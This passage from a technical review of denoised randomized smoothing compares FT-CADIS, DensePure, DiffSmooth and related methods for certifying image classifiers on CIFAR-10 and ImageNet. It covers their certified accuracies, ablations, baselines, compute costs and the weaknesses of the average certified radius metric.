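3. If it labels none of them y, keep the one with the lowest loss, so that every training image contributes something.
4. Compute the selective cross-entropy loss on the kept images.
5. If the classifier labelled all M images y, compute an adversarial loss as well.
6. Add the adversarial loss, multiplied by a weight λ, to the selective loss, and update the classifier.

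The selective loss is

(1/M) · Σ −log f_y(x̂ᵢ), summed over the kept images x̂ᵢ,

where f_y is the classifier's confidence in y. Suppose the classifier gives y a confidence of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 on three copies and 0.05 on a fourth, which it mislabels. Plain cross-entropy gives a loss of 0.96, and the mislabelled copy accounts for 78% of it. The selective loss is 0.21.

The sum is divided by M even when fewer denoised copies remain, so a photograph with one kept copy out of four counts for much less than a photograph with all four. The method therefore also shifts weight from hard photographs to easy ones.

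Because of the fallback in step 3, the method never drops more than one copy of a photograph on ImageNet, where M = 2. If the denoiser changes the class of both copies, one of them still goes into training under the original label. With M = 1, the method drops nothing, and the selective loss is the same as plain cross-entropy.

The target of the adversarial loss is ŷ, the average of the classifier's M confidence vectors. For each denoised image, the method searches within a small distance ε, usually 0.25, for the change that moves the classifier's output furthest from ŷ, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The loss uses only the largest of the M resulting divergences. The search takes four gradient steps on CIFAR-10 and one on ImageNet.

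On CIFAR-10, Jang and colleagues update all 86 million parameters of a vision transformer. On ImageNet they use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a weight matrix W and trains a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. They add rank-4 corrections to the query and value matrices in each attention layer and also train the final classification layer. In total they train 0.9 million of 87 million parameters, or 1%. For a transformer of this size, about 150,000 of those are in the corrections and the rest are in the classification layer. Training only these parameters hardly lowers the average certified radius (ACR). At σ = 0.5 it is 1.001, compared with 1.013 when the whole network is trained.

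### Results on ImageNet

Jang and colleagues certified 1,000 images with N = 10,000, the same numbers that Carlini and colleagues used for DDS. Each cell gives the certified accuracy of DDS and then of FT-CADIS, in percent:

| σ | r = 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8 → 81.1 | 71.1 → 71.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 77.1 → 77.0 | 67.8 → 69.3 | 54.3 → 60.1 | 38.1 → 45.8 | 0 |
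| 1.00 | 60.0 → 66.2 | 50.0 → 60.7 | 42.0 → 54.0 | 35.5 → 46.4 | 29.5 → 39.4 |

At radius 1.5, the paper's headline comparison of 45.8% against 38.1% slightly understates the method's performance, since the classifier for σ = 1.0 certifies 46.4% there. The gains grow with the noise, as expected of a method that targets hallucinated images.

But the two rows also use different classifiers. DDS uses a BEiT with 305 million parameters, while FT-CADIS uses a vision transformer with 87 million, pretrained on two billion captioned web images. The smaller network is presumably a disadvantage, but the different training data could help or hurt. Jang and colleagues don't report certified accuracy on ImageNet for their transformer without fine-tuning or with plain fine-tuning, so the table can't separate the effect of selecting images from the effect of fine-tuning itself.

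The closest substitute is the plain fine-tuning baseline of Hedayatnia and colleagues, which uses a BEiT-v2 of the same size and comes within about three points of FT-CADIS at radii 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. They tested on only 100 images, so the true differences could be several points larger or smaller. Still, on this evidence, plain fine-tuning could explain the whole ImageNet gain.

Jang and colleagues also say that their method overcomes a severe loss of accuracy in CAT-RS, which certifies only 38% at radius 0.5 in their ImageNet table. That row appears to come from a single classifier at σ = 1.0, because its accuracy at radius 0 is 44% in every column. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao et al., 2024) lists 43.6% at radius 0 for both CAT-RS and plain noise training at that σ. The low figure is therefore due more to the high noise and the older ResNet-50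 than to confidence-aware training.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Here the comparison with DDS is cleaner, because Jang and colleagues use the same transformer and the same diffusion model as Carlini and colleagues. These are the certified accuracies on the full test set with the best σ at each radius, in percent:

| Method | r = 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best noise-trained classifier, no denoiser | 73.0 | 60.4 | 52.4 | 39.8 |
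| DDS, off the shelf | 76.7 | 63.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 |
| DDS, plain fine-tuning | 79.3 | 65.5 | 48.7 | 35.5 |
| FT-CADIS | 80.3 | 68.4 | 54.5 | 39.9 |

FT-CADIS beats plain fine-tuning by 1 to 6 points. Its lead over the noise-trained classifiers disappears at radius 1.0, and at 1.25 it trails them, 31.6% to 36.0%. The classifiers in that comparison differ, since noise-trained methods on CIFAR-10 typically use a ResNet-110 with 1.7 million parameters and no extra data.

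At radius 0, FT-CADIS is about as accurate as the off-the-shelf transformer it fine-tunes, with 88.7%, 74.9% and 49.6% at the three noise levels against 88.1%, 77.0% and 49.5%. Plain fine-tuning raises accuracy to 91.2% at σ = 0.25 and 81.5% at σ = 0.5. FT-CADIS certifies larger radii than plain fine-tuning but lacks this gain in accuracy.

The same trade-off appears with a ResNet-110 at σ = 0.5. FT-CADIS has a certified accuracy of 68.8% at radius 0 and 38.3% at radius 1.0, against 75.0% and 30.9% for the baseline. Jang and colleagues label the baseline just "DDS", but it is probably the fine-tuned version, because Carlini's larger Wide-ResNet reaches only 65.8% at radius 0 without fine-tuning.

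If so, two papers have fine-tuned a ResNet-110 on denoised images at σ = 0.5 with very different results. Hedayatnia's version certifies 42.8% at radius 1.0, 12 points above Jang's baseline and also above FT-CADIS. The papers use different test images and training schedules. Small test sets alone are unlikely to produce a 12-point gap, so the training schedule may matter more than the choice of images.

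Jang and colleagues also convert their certificates to cover perturbations that change each pixel value by at most 2 levels out of 255. On CIFAR-10, such a perturbation has a Euclidean length of at most 0.43. They report that FT-CADIS certifies 71.8% of images against these perturbations and DDS certifies 62.9%. But DDS certifies 63.0% at the larger radius of 0.5, so its true figure must be at least 63.0% and the gain at most 8.8 points.

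### Taking the losses apart

The most direct test of the argument is an ablation at σ = 1.0 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with somewhat shorter training than in the main experiments. Certified accuracies are in percent:

| Training loss | ACR | r = 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 0.633 | 54.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 17.3 |
| Plain cross-entropy and masked adversarial loss | 0.726 | 52.4 | 40.4 | 31.2 | 21.9 |
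| Selective cross-entropy and masked adversarial loss (FT-CADIS) | 0.784 | 48.1 | 40.6 | 32.5 | 23.7 |
| Selective cross-entropy and unmasked adversarial loss | 0.374 | 11.2 | 10.4 | 10.2 | 10.2 |

"Masked" means that the adversarial loss applies only to photographs whose M denoised copies all qualify.

Plain cross-entropy has the highest accuracy at radius 0, 6.3 points above FT-CADIS. The adversarial loss accounts for 2.0 points of that difference. Leaving out wrong-class images accounts for the other 4.3, though it should have raised accuracy if training on those images were harmful.

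In return, selection adds 0.2 points at radius 0.5, 1.3 at 1.0 and 1.8 at 1.5. These gains are small for a test of 1,000 images. The adversarial loss adds more at large radii, 3.1 points at 1.0 and 4.6 at 1.5, and reduces accuracy less at radius 0. Jang and colleagues did not test the selective loss without the adversarial one, so each loss's share of the gains could differ if they were added in the other order.

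Selection raises the ACR, the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, by 0.058, which seems like a lot given the small gains in certified accuracy. The areas computed from the reported accuracies are almost the same with and without selection up to radius 1.5, so about 0.054 of the 0.058 comes from larger radii, where the paper gives no accuracies. Selection mostly gives a very large radius to images that the classifier already labels reliably, but it loses correct labels on borderline images, about 43 of the 1,000 test images at radius 0.

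Sun and colleagues get a similar trade-off without a denoiser or any claim about false labels. They train on Gaussian-noised CIFAR-10 images and, after a warm-up, discard every training image that the classifier usually gets wrong under noise. At σ = 1.0, this raises the ACR from 0.534 to 0.665 and certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 23.8% to 28.7%, but lowers accuracy at radius 0 from 51.5% to 46.8%. They did this to show that ignoring hard images is enough to raise the ACR.

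They also measured how strongly easy and hard images affect the network's weights during training. Easy images have 0.45 times as much effect as hard ones with plain noise training, and 4.28 times as much with CAT-RS, the forerunner of FT-CADIS. Much of FT-CADIS's gain probably comes from the same shift toward easy images. Discarding hard images doesn't always reduce accuracy, though. At σ = 0.5, it raised Sun's accuracy at radius 0 from 65.7% to 68.4%.

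Without the mask, the adversarial loss applies to every photograph, and accuracy falls to about 10%, which is chance level for ten classes. Jang and colleagues explain that the mask prevents training on adversarial images that have lost their original meaning.

The classifier seems to give nearly every image the same label. Its certified accuracy stays at 10.2% from radius 0.75 to 1.5, which is what such a classifier would score. If it certified a tenth of the images at the largest possible radius of 3.8, its ACR would be about 0.39, close to the reported 0.374.

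The adversarial loss allows this collapse because its target is the classifier's own average output, not the true label, so a classifier that gives the same answer for everything has an adversarial loss of zero. The selective loss should prevent this, but it weakens as the classifier collapses. Once the classifier calls everything a frog, each frog photograph contributes all four copies to training and every other photograph contributes only one. The mask applies the adversarial loss only when the classifier is already right on all M copies, so the target is almost always the correct class.

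Using the true label as the target without a mask would test this explanation. Jang and colleagues tried the true label only with the mask, at σ = 0.5, where it made almost no difference (an ACR of 0.802 against 0.806).

The weight λ controls the same trade-off between accuracy and radius. At σ = 0.5, raising λ from 0.5 to 8 lowers accuracy at radius 0 from 75.7% to 68.6% and raises certified accuracy at radius 1.5 from 22.8% to 28.5%. Increasing M from 1 to 8 has nearly the same effect, lowering the first from 75.6% to 70.4% and raising the second from 21.6% to 27.9%. Jang and colleagues attribute the effect of M to the classifier seeing more denoised images, which reduces the covariate shift. But a smaller covariate shift should raise accuracy at radius 0, and here it falls. A larger M also gives the adversarial loss more copies from which to take the worst, which would explain both changes.

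### The classifier judges its own training data

The selection rule uses the classifier being trained, so at first it discards many of the blurry but faithful images that would be most useful for training. Jang and colleagues therefore repeat the selection at every training iteration.

They compare this with a selection that stays fixed during training. Each cell gives the certified accuracy with the fixed selection and then with the updated one:

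| σ | r = 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 91.1 → 87.9 | 66.7 → 68.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 75.4 → 72.2 | 56.0 → 57.2 | 36.2 → 40.3 | 21.6 → 25.9 |
| 1.00 | 53.4 → 48.1 | 38.2 → 40.6 | 27.3 → 32.4 | 16.4 → 23.8 |

Updating the selection matters for large radii. At σ = 1.0, where hallucinated images are most common, a fixed selection based on the original classifier does no better than plain cross-entropy (ACR 0.626 against 0.633), even though it includes the adversarial loss. This weakens the paper's starting claim that an off-the-shelf classifier's confidence can effectively identify hallucinated images.

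Updating lowers accuracy at radius 0 by 3 to 5 points at every noise level, whereas accuracy would be expected to rise if updating helped mainly by bringing back blurry but faithful images. The paper's better explanation is that more photographs pass the mask as the classifier improves, so the adversarial loss applies to more of them. Updating then works mostly as a schedule that gradually shifts training from accuracy to robustness.

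Updating the judge only partly answers the objection. An updated judge no longer rejects images just because they are blurry, but it has learned from its own earlier choices. It may still accept a dog as a cat because of the background. If it keeps misclassifying a certain kind of cat, those images keep a low weight and it has less chance to learn them.

One could use a separate, fixed network to compare the features of the denoised image with those of the clean original, which is available during training. This would avoid both problems, but Jang and colleagues did not try it.

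Jeong and Shin deal with ambiguous images by fine-tuning the diffusion model, without removing the images from the classifier's training data. They train the diffusion model to denoise consistently when the original is recoverable and to produce varied images when it isn't, and they combine this with smoothing at several noise levels. In Jang's CIFAR-10 comparison for radius 1.0, their method is 85.1% accurate on unaltered images, against 74.9% for FT-CADIS, but it certifies only 32.9%, against 39.9%.

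In *Denoised Smoothing with Sample Rejection for Robustifying Pretrained Classifiers*, Sheikholeslami, Lin and colleagues observe that a pretrained classifier is often quite uncertain about denoised images. They instead add a "rejector" that lets the system decline to classify some of these images at prediction time.

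## How much certified accuracy each fix recovers, and at what cost

The papers on these fixes used different test images and different classifiers, and on CIFAR-10 some of them drew ten times as many noisy copies as others. The tables in this section put their certified accuracies side by side, in percent, with the best σ at each radius. All the ImageNet results use N = 10,000:

| Procedure | Tested by | Classifier | Test images | r = 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
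|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDS | Carlini and colleagues | BEiT, 305M parameters | 1,000 | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| DDS, rerun | Xiao and colleagues | same BEiT | 500 | 74.0 | 59.8 | 47.0 | 31.0 | 19.0 |
| DensePure, 40 votes | Xiao and colleagues | same BEiT | 500 | 77.8 | 67.0 | 54.6 | 42.2 | 25.8 |
| Noise-trained, no denoiser | Zhang and colleagues | noise-trained BEiT | 500 | 70.2 | 51.8 | 38.4 | 32.0 | 17.0 |
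| DiffSmooth | Zhang and colleagues | noise-trained BEiT | 500 | 77.2 | 63.2 | 53.0 | 37.6 | 24.8 |
| FT-CADIS | Jang and colleagues | fine-tuned transformer, 87M | 1,000 | 71.9 | 60.1 | 46.4 | 39.4 | – |

Hedayatnia and colleagues tested their adversarial fine-tuning on only 100 ImageNet images, too few to compare with these rows. Their figures are 74, 64, 56, 40 and 29.

For CIFAR-10:

| Procedure | Tested by | Classifier | Test images | N | r = 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
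|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDS | Carlini and colleagues | vision transformer | 10,000 | 100,000 | 76.7 | 63.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 |
| DDS, rerun | Xiao and colleagues | same transformer | 500 | 100,000 | 73.8 | 56.2 | 41.6 | 31.0 |
| Fine-tuned consistency model | Li and colleagues | vision transformer | 500 | 10,000 | 79.4 | 62.4 | 43.8 | 35.4 |
| DensePure, 40 votes | Xiao and colleagues | same transformer as DDS | 500 | 100,000 | 76.6 | 64.6 | 50.4 | 37.4 |
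| DiffSmooth, extra data | Zhang and colleagues | noise-trained ResNet-110 | 500 | 100,000 | 76.2 | 65.6 | 57.0 | 43.6 |
| DDS, plain fine-tuning | Carlini and colleagues | fine-tuned transformer | 10,000 | 100,000 | 79.3 | 65.5 | 48.7 | 35.5 |
| FT-CADIS | Jang and colleagues | fine-tuned transformer | 10,000 | 100,000 | 80.3 | 68.4 | 54.5 | 39.9 |
| Fine-tuning on adversarial noise | Hedayatnia and colleagues | fine-tuned ResNet-110 | 500 | 10,000 | 69.6 | 62.8 | 54.6 | 46.6 |

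DensePure, from 2022, has the highest ImageNet figure in every column of the table. Hedayatnia's 2025 results are 1.4 points higher at radius 1.5 and 3.2 points higher at radius 3.0, but these differences are well within the error of a 100-image test. Going by these results, a diffusion denoiser with the best available fix certifies roughly three quarters of ImageNet photographs at radius 0.5, half at 1.5 and a quarter at 3.0.

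The best method on CIFAR-10 depends on the radius. FT-CADIS leads up to radius 0.5, DiffSmooth at 0.75 and the 2025 adversarial fine-tuning method at 1.0. The last two use a ResNet-110, which is about a fiftieth the size of the transformer, so training seems to matter more than classifier size at larger radii.

### Two baselines for the same method

The two DDS rows for ImageNet differ: at radius 1.5, Carlini and colleagues reported 38.1%, while Xiao and colleagues got 47.0% when they reran the method. The rows should agree, because the rerun used the same diffusion model and classifier. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, the rerun got 56.2%, lower than the original 63.0%.

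Both gaps are about three standard errors wide for a test of 500 images, so chance in the choice of test images is unlikely to explain them. At radius 0, the two runs have almost the same accuracy at the noise levels concerned (77.2% and 77.1% on ImageNet at σ = 0.5, and 88.0% and 88.1% on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25). They therefore differ in how consistently they classify noisy copies of the same image, which a small difference in implementation could explain.

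On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues also tested 500 images and got 55.6% for DDS at radius 0.5, very close to Xiao's figure. The two teams share authors, so they may have used the same 500 images or the same code.

The choice of baseline changes the size of every reported gain. On ImageNet, in percentage points:

| Procedure | Gain over | r = 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
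| DensePure | published DDS | 6.7 | 12.7 | 16.5 | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| DensePure | DDS rerun | 3.8 | 7.2 | 7.6 | 11.2 | 6.8 |
| DiffSmooth | published DDS | 6.1 | 8.9 | 14.9 | 8.1 | 11.7 |
| DiffSmooth | DDS rerun | 3.2 | 3.4 | 6.0 | 6.6 | 5.8 |
| FT-CADIS | published DDS | 0.8 | 5.8 | 8.3 | 9.9 | – |
| FT-CADIS | DDS rerun | −2.1 | 0.3 | −0.6 | 8.4 | – |

Averaged over the five radii, DensePure gains 12.3 points over the published DDS results and 7.3 over the rerun. DiffSmooth gains 9.9 and 5.0 points, respectively. If the rerun is right, FT-CADIS has no advantage below radius 2.0, though it uses a much smaller classifier than either DDS row.

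On CIFAR-10 the effect goes the other way:

| Procedure | Gain over | r = 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DensePure | published DDS | −0.1 | 1.6 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| DensePure | DDS rerun | 2.8 | 8.4 | 8.8 | 6.4 |
| FT-CADIS | published DDS | 3.6 | 5.4 | 9.2 | 7.8 |
| FT-CADIS | DDS rerun | 6.5 | 12.2 | 12.9 | 8.9 |

For DensePure, the DDS rerun is the fairer baseline, since the same team presumably ran both methods on the same 500 images. Using the same images also makes the estimated gain more precise than either method's accuracy figure. At radius 1.5 on ImageNet, DensePure certifies 38 more images than DDS. The standard error of that gain would be about 1.2 points if DensePure certified every image that DDS did, and about 1.8 if the two methods disagreed on 80 images. Comparing Xiao's 500 images with Carlini's 1,000 gives a standard error of about 2.7 points, without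 counting any differences in implementation.

On CIFAR-10, the published figure is the better baseline for FT-CADIS because both teams used the full test set. FT-CADIS's gains of 3.6 to 9.2 points are much larger than the sampling error, which is about half a point for each figure. On ImageNet, Jang's 1,000 images may differ from Carlini's, so gains of less than about 4 points could be due to chance.

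Jang and colleagues note that the ImageNet figures for noise-trained classifiers use N = 100,000 copies, ten times as many as the figures for denoised classifiers. At σ = 1.0, certifying a radius of 3.0 allows only three wrong labels among 10,000 copies (0.03%) but about 100 among 100,000 (0.1%). DDS therefore faces a stricter test at the radius where it trails these classifiers most.

The effect seems modest, however. Zhang and colleagues recertified two noise-trained classifiers with N = 10,000 and got certified accuracies of 10.4% and 18.8% at radius 3.0, compared with the published 12.0% and 20.0%. These drops of one to two points are a small part of the 10 points by which DDS trails the best noise-trained method at that radius.

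### The time needed for one certificate

Zhang and colleagues needed 553 seconds to denoise 10,000 copies of an ImageNet image on one NVIDIA RTX A6000 graphics card. At that speed, the four million diffusion calls per image in DensePure's main setting take about 61 hours. The 400,000 classifications add only about seven minutes. In the table, the times for DDS and DiffSmooth are measurements with a ResNet-50, and those for DensePure are extrapolations from the same measurements:

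| Procedure | Diffusion calls per image | Classifier calls per image | Time per image | Training beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDS | 10,000 | 10,000 | 9.4 minutes | none |
| DiffSmooth, 5 local draws | 10,000 | 50,000 | 10.1 minutes | noise-trained classifier |
| DiffSmooth, 21 local draws | 10,000 | 210,000 | 12.9 minutes | noise-trained classifier |
| DensePure, 10 votes of 2 steps | 200,000 | 100,000 | about 3 hours | none |
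| DensePure, 40 votes of 10 steps | 4,000,000 | 400,000 | about 62 hours | none |
| FT-CADIS | 10,000 | 10,000 | similar to DDS | 8.4 GPU-days per noise level |

Certifying 500 images at one noise level with the full DensePure setting would take the card about three and a half years. Predicting without a certificate takes fewer copies, but denoising even 100 copies would take 37 minutes, compared with under six seconds for DDS.

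On CIFAR-10, the same card takes 90 seconds to denoise 100,000 copies of an image in one step. Forty votes of ten steps each would take about 10 hours per image. The deterministic EDM sampler, which gains a point or two, would take a little under an hour if its network ran at the same speed.

Fine-tuning requires extra computation only once, however many images are certified afterward. Jang and colleagues needed about 51 hours on four A6000 cards for one ImageNet run and about eight hours on four older cards for CIFAR-10. The ImageNet run takes as much computing time as certifying about 1,300 images with DDS, or between three and four images with the full DensePure setting. Fine-tuning therefore takes far less computation than voting for anyone who can retrain the classifier and has more than a handful of images to certify. DensePure leaves the classifier's weights unchanged, so it also works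 when, for instance, the classifier sits behind a public interface, where Jang and colleagues concede that their method cannot be applied directly.

Local smoothing would take longer with a large classifier than the ResNet-50 timings suggest. BEiT has about 12 times as many parameters as a ResNet-50. If running time grew in proportion to parameter count, which is only a rough guide, 21 local draws would take about 45 minutes and the whole certificate about 54. With five draws, the whole certificate would take about 20 minutes.

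DiffSmooth is still much faster than DensePure, which takes between 70 and 290 times as long, depending on the speed of the classifier. In tests of both on 500 ImageNet images with a BEiT classifier at σ = 0.5, DensePure's certified accuracy is higher by 1.0 points at radius 0, 3.8 at radii 0.5 and 1.0, and 1.8 at radius 1.5. Each difference is within sampling error, though all four favor DensePure.

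The classifier can also take up most of the running time on small images. The CIFAR-10 transformer in FT-CADIS uses images enlarged to 224 × 224 pixels. Jang and colleagues report about nine minutes per CIFAR-10 image on seven RTX 2080 Ti cards, while Zhang's ResNet-110 pipeline takes 97 seconds on one newer card. The older cards explain some of the difference, but classifying the enlarged images probably takes a large part of the time. If so, repeating the classification saves little time compared with repeating the denoising.

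A fair comparison would also give DDS the same budget as DensePure. Four million noisy copies raise the maximum certifiable radius from 3.2σ to about 4.6σ, or from 0.80 to 1.16 at σ = 0.25. To certify an image at radius 1.0, DDS could mislabel at most about 90 of the four million copies. It is unclear how many photographs would meet this requirement, but certifying at σ = 0.25 would avoid the high noise that causes the trouble.

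### Using less noise where possible

Many images do not need high noise to get a good radius, and a system can choose the noise level for each image. Jeong and Shin's multi-scale method smooths the same classifier at several noise levels. It starts at the highest level, accepts the label if it is clear enough, and otherwise moves to a lower level.

Choosing the noise level separately for each input complicates the certificate, because an attacker can try to change the level as well as the label. Suppose the system has two levels, σ = 1.0 and σ = 0.25, and uses the high level only if more than half of the noisy copies there get the same label. For one cat photograph, no label gets a majority at the high level, so the system uses the low level. There, 99.9% of copies are classified as cat, which gives a radius of 0.77. But at the high level, 30% of copies are classified as dog. By the usual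 argument, a perturbation of length 0.52 might raise dog's share above one half, and the system would then return dog. The certified radius is the smaller of the two distances, 0.52.

If the same 30% of wrong labels were split evenly among three classes, each would need a perturbation of at least 1.28 to win, and the radius would rise back to 0.77. This is why Jeong and Shin fine-tune their diffusion model to produce varied outputs on ambiguous copies.

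Jang and colleagues list the multi-scale results beside those for DDS and FT-CADIS. Each cell gives the accuracy on unaltered images and then the certified accuracy:

| Dataset and radius | DDS | Multi-scale smoothing | FT-CADIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 88.1 / 63.0 | 90.3 / 61.9 | 88.7 / 68.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 77.0 / 32.1 | 85.1 / 32.9 | 74.9 / 39.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 1.5 | – | 79.6 / 16.2 | 74.9 / 23.5 |
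| ImageNet, 0.5 | 82.8 / 71.1 | 76.6 / 54.6 | 81.1 / 71.9 |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 77.1 / 54.3 | 76.6 / 39.8 | 77.0 / 60.1 |
| ImageNet, 1.5 | 77.1 / 38.1 | 76.6 / 23.0 | 77.0 / 45.8 |
| ImageNet, 2.0 | 60.0 / 29.5 | 69.0 / 14.6 | 66.2 / 39.4 |

On CIFAR-10, multi-scale smoothing is 8 points more accurate than DDS on unaltered images and certifies about as many images at radius 1.0. Plain fine-tuning of the classifier gives part of the same benefit, with 81.5% accuracy on unaltered images and 35.5% certified accuracy at radius 1.0.

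On ImageNet, multi-scale smoothing's certified accuracy is 15 to 17 points lower than that of DDS at every radius, and it is more accurate on unaltered images only in the last row. Its classifier is much smaller than BEiT, which may account for part of the shortfall. FT-CADIS does much better with a transformer of the same size, but it also retrains that transformer. Fine-tuning the 552-million-parameter diffusion model for multi-scale smoothing took 32 GPU-days. Certification takes longer too, because an image that reaches the lowest of the three noise levels needs a full set of noisy copies at each level.

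Dual Randomized Smoothing uses a second smoothed model to predict σ for each image. It also takes the smaller of two radii, because the guarantee for the label holds only while the predicted σ stays the same. The second model would increase DDS's time from 9.4 minutes to about 15.

In Carlini's test, DDS with σ fixed at 0.5 certifies 4.5 to 7.2 percentage points more ImageNet images at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 than the dual system does with its fine-tuned BEiT. But it certifies nothing beyond 1.6, while the dual system still certifies some images at 2.0. Two runs of plain DDS can differ so much that the gap is weak evidence of a difference between the methods. Unlike the best-σ rows in the main tables, the dual figures all come from a single system that someone could deploy.

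### Doing without the diffusion model

Denoising takes 98% of the time in Zhang's DDS measurement, so a classifier that labels noisy images directly would certify an ImageNet image in seconds. In Zhang's tests, a noise-trained BEiT without a denoiser comes within 2.5 points of the published DDS certified accuracy up to radius 1.0, ties with it at 1.5 and is 2.5 to 4 points ahead at 2.0 and 3.0. It is 4 to 9 points behind Xiao's rerun of DDS up to radius 1.5. In both comparisons, 30 epochs of training on noisy photographs recover most of the certified accuracy that the diffusion model adds.

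*Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025), whose network is called rRCM, goes further by classifying noisy images directly, without first generating clean ones. Its linear classifier's accuracies are for single noisy images, so they are not comparable with the certified accuracies in the tables. A network the size of a ResNet-50 would need about 11 seconds to process 10,000 noisy copies on Zhang's GPU, about a fiftieth of the time DDS takes.

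### Why the average certified radius can mislead

The ACR summarizes a row of certified accuracies in one number, but it can mislead when used to rank methods. The certified radius grows steeply as predictions approach unanimity, so the average depends mostly on easy images.

With σ = 1.0 and no sampling error, raising the share of an image's noisy copies that are classified correctly from 0.49 to 0.60 turns an abstention into a correct answer and adds 0.25 to the image's radius. Raising another image's share from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 0.76 without changing the answer. A training method that improves images the classifier already handles well can therefore raise ACR three times as fast as one that corrects borderline images. This is how Sun and colleagues could raise ACR just by discarding hard images.

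The collapsed classifier in Jang's ablation seems to give nearly every image the same label, yet its ACR was more than half that of plain fine-tuning. The ACR of such a classifier also depends on the number of noisy copies, N. At σ = 1.0, the same classifier has an ACR of about 0.38 with N = 100,000 and 0.32 with N = 10,000.

The weight λ on the adversarial loss in FT-CADIS gives a less extreme case. With σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, raising λ from 0.5 to 8 increases the ACR from 0.786 to 0.823 but lowers certified accuracy by 2.5 points at radius 0.25. Certified accuracy hardly changes at 0.5 and 0.75, and all of the improvement is at radii of 1.0 and above.

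Higher noise raises ACR even more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. As σ rises from 0.25 to 1.0, DiffSmooth's ACR with a BEiT more than doubles, while its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 falls from 77.2% to 55.8%.

The metric also penalizes methods with other aims. On ImageNet at σ = 0.5, Jang and colleagues report ACRs of 0.743 for multi-scale smoothing, 0.896 for DDS and 1.013 for FT-CADIS. Multi-scale smoothing is designed to keep accuracy on unaltered images high, which has little effect on the average radius.
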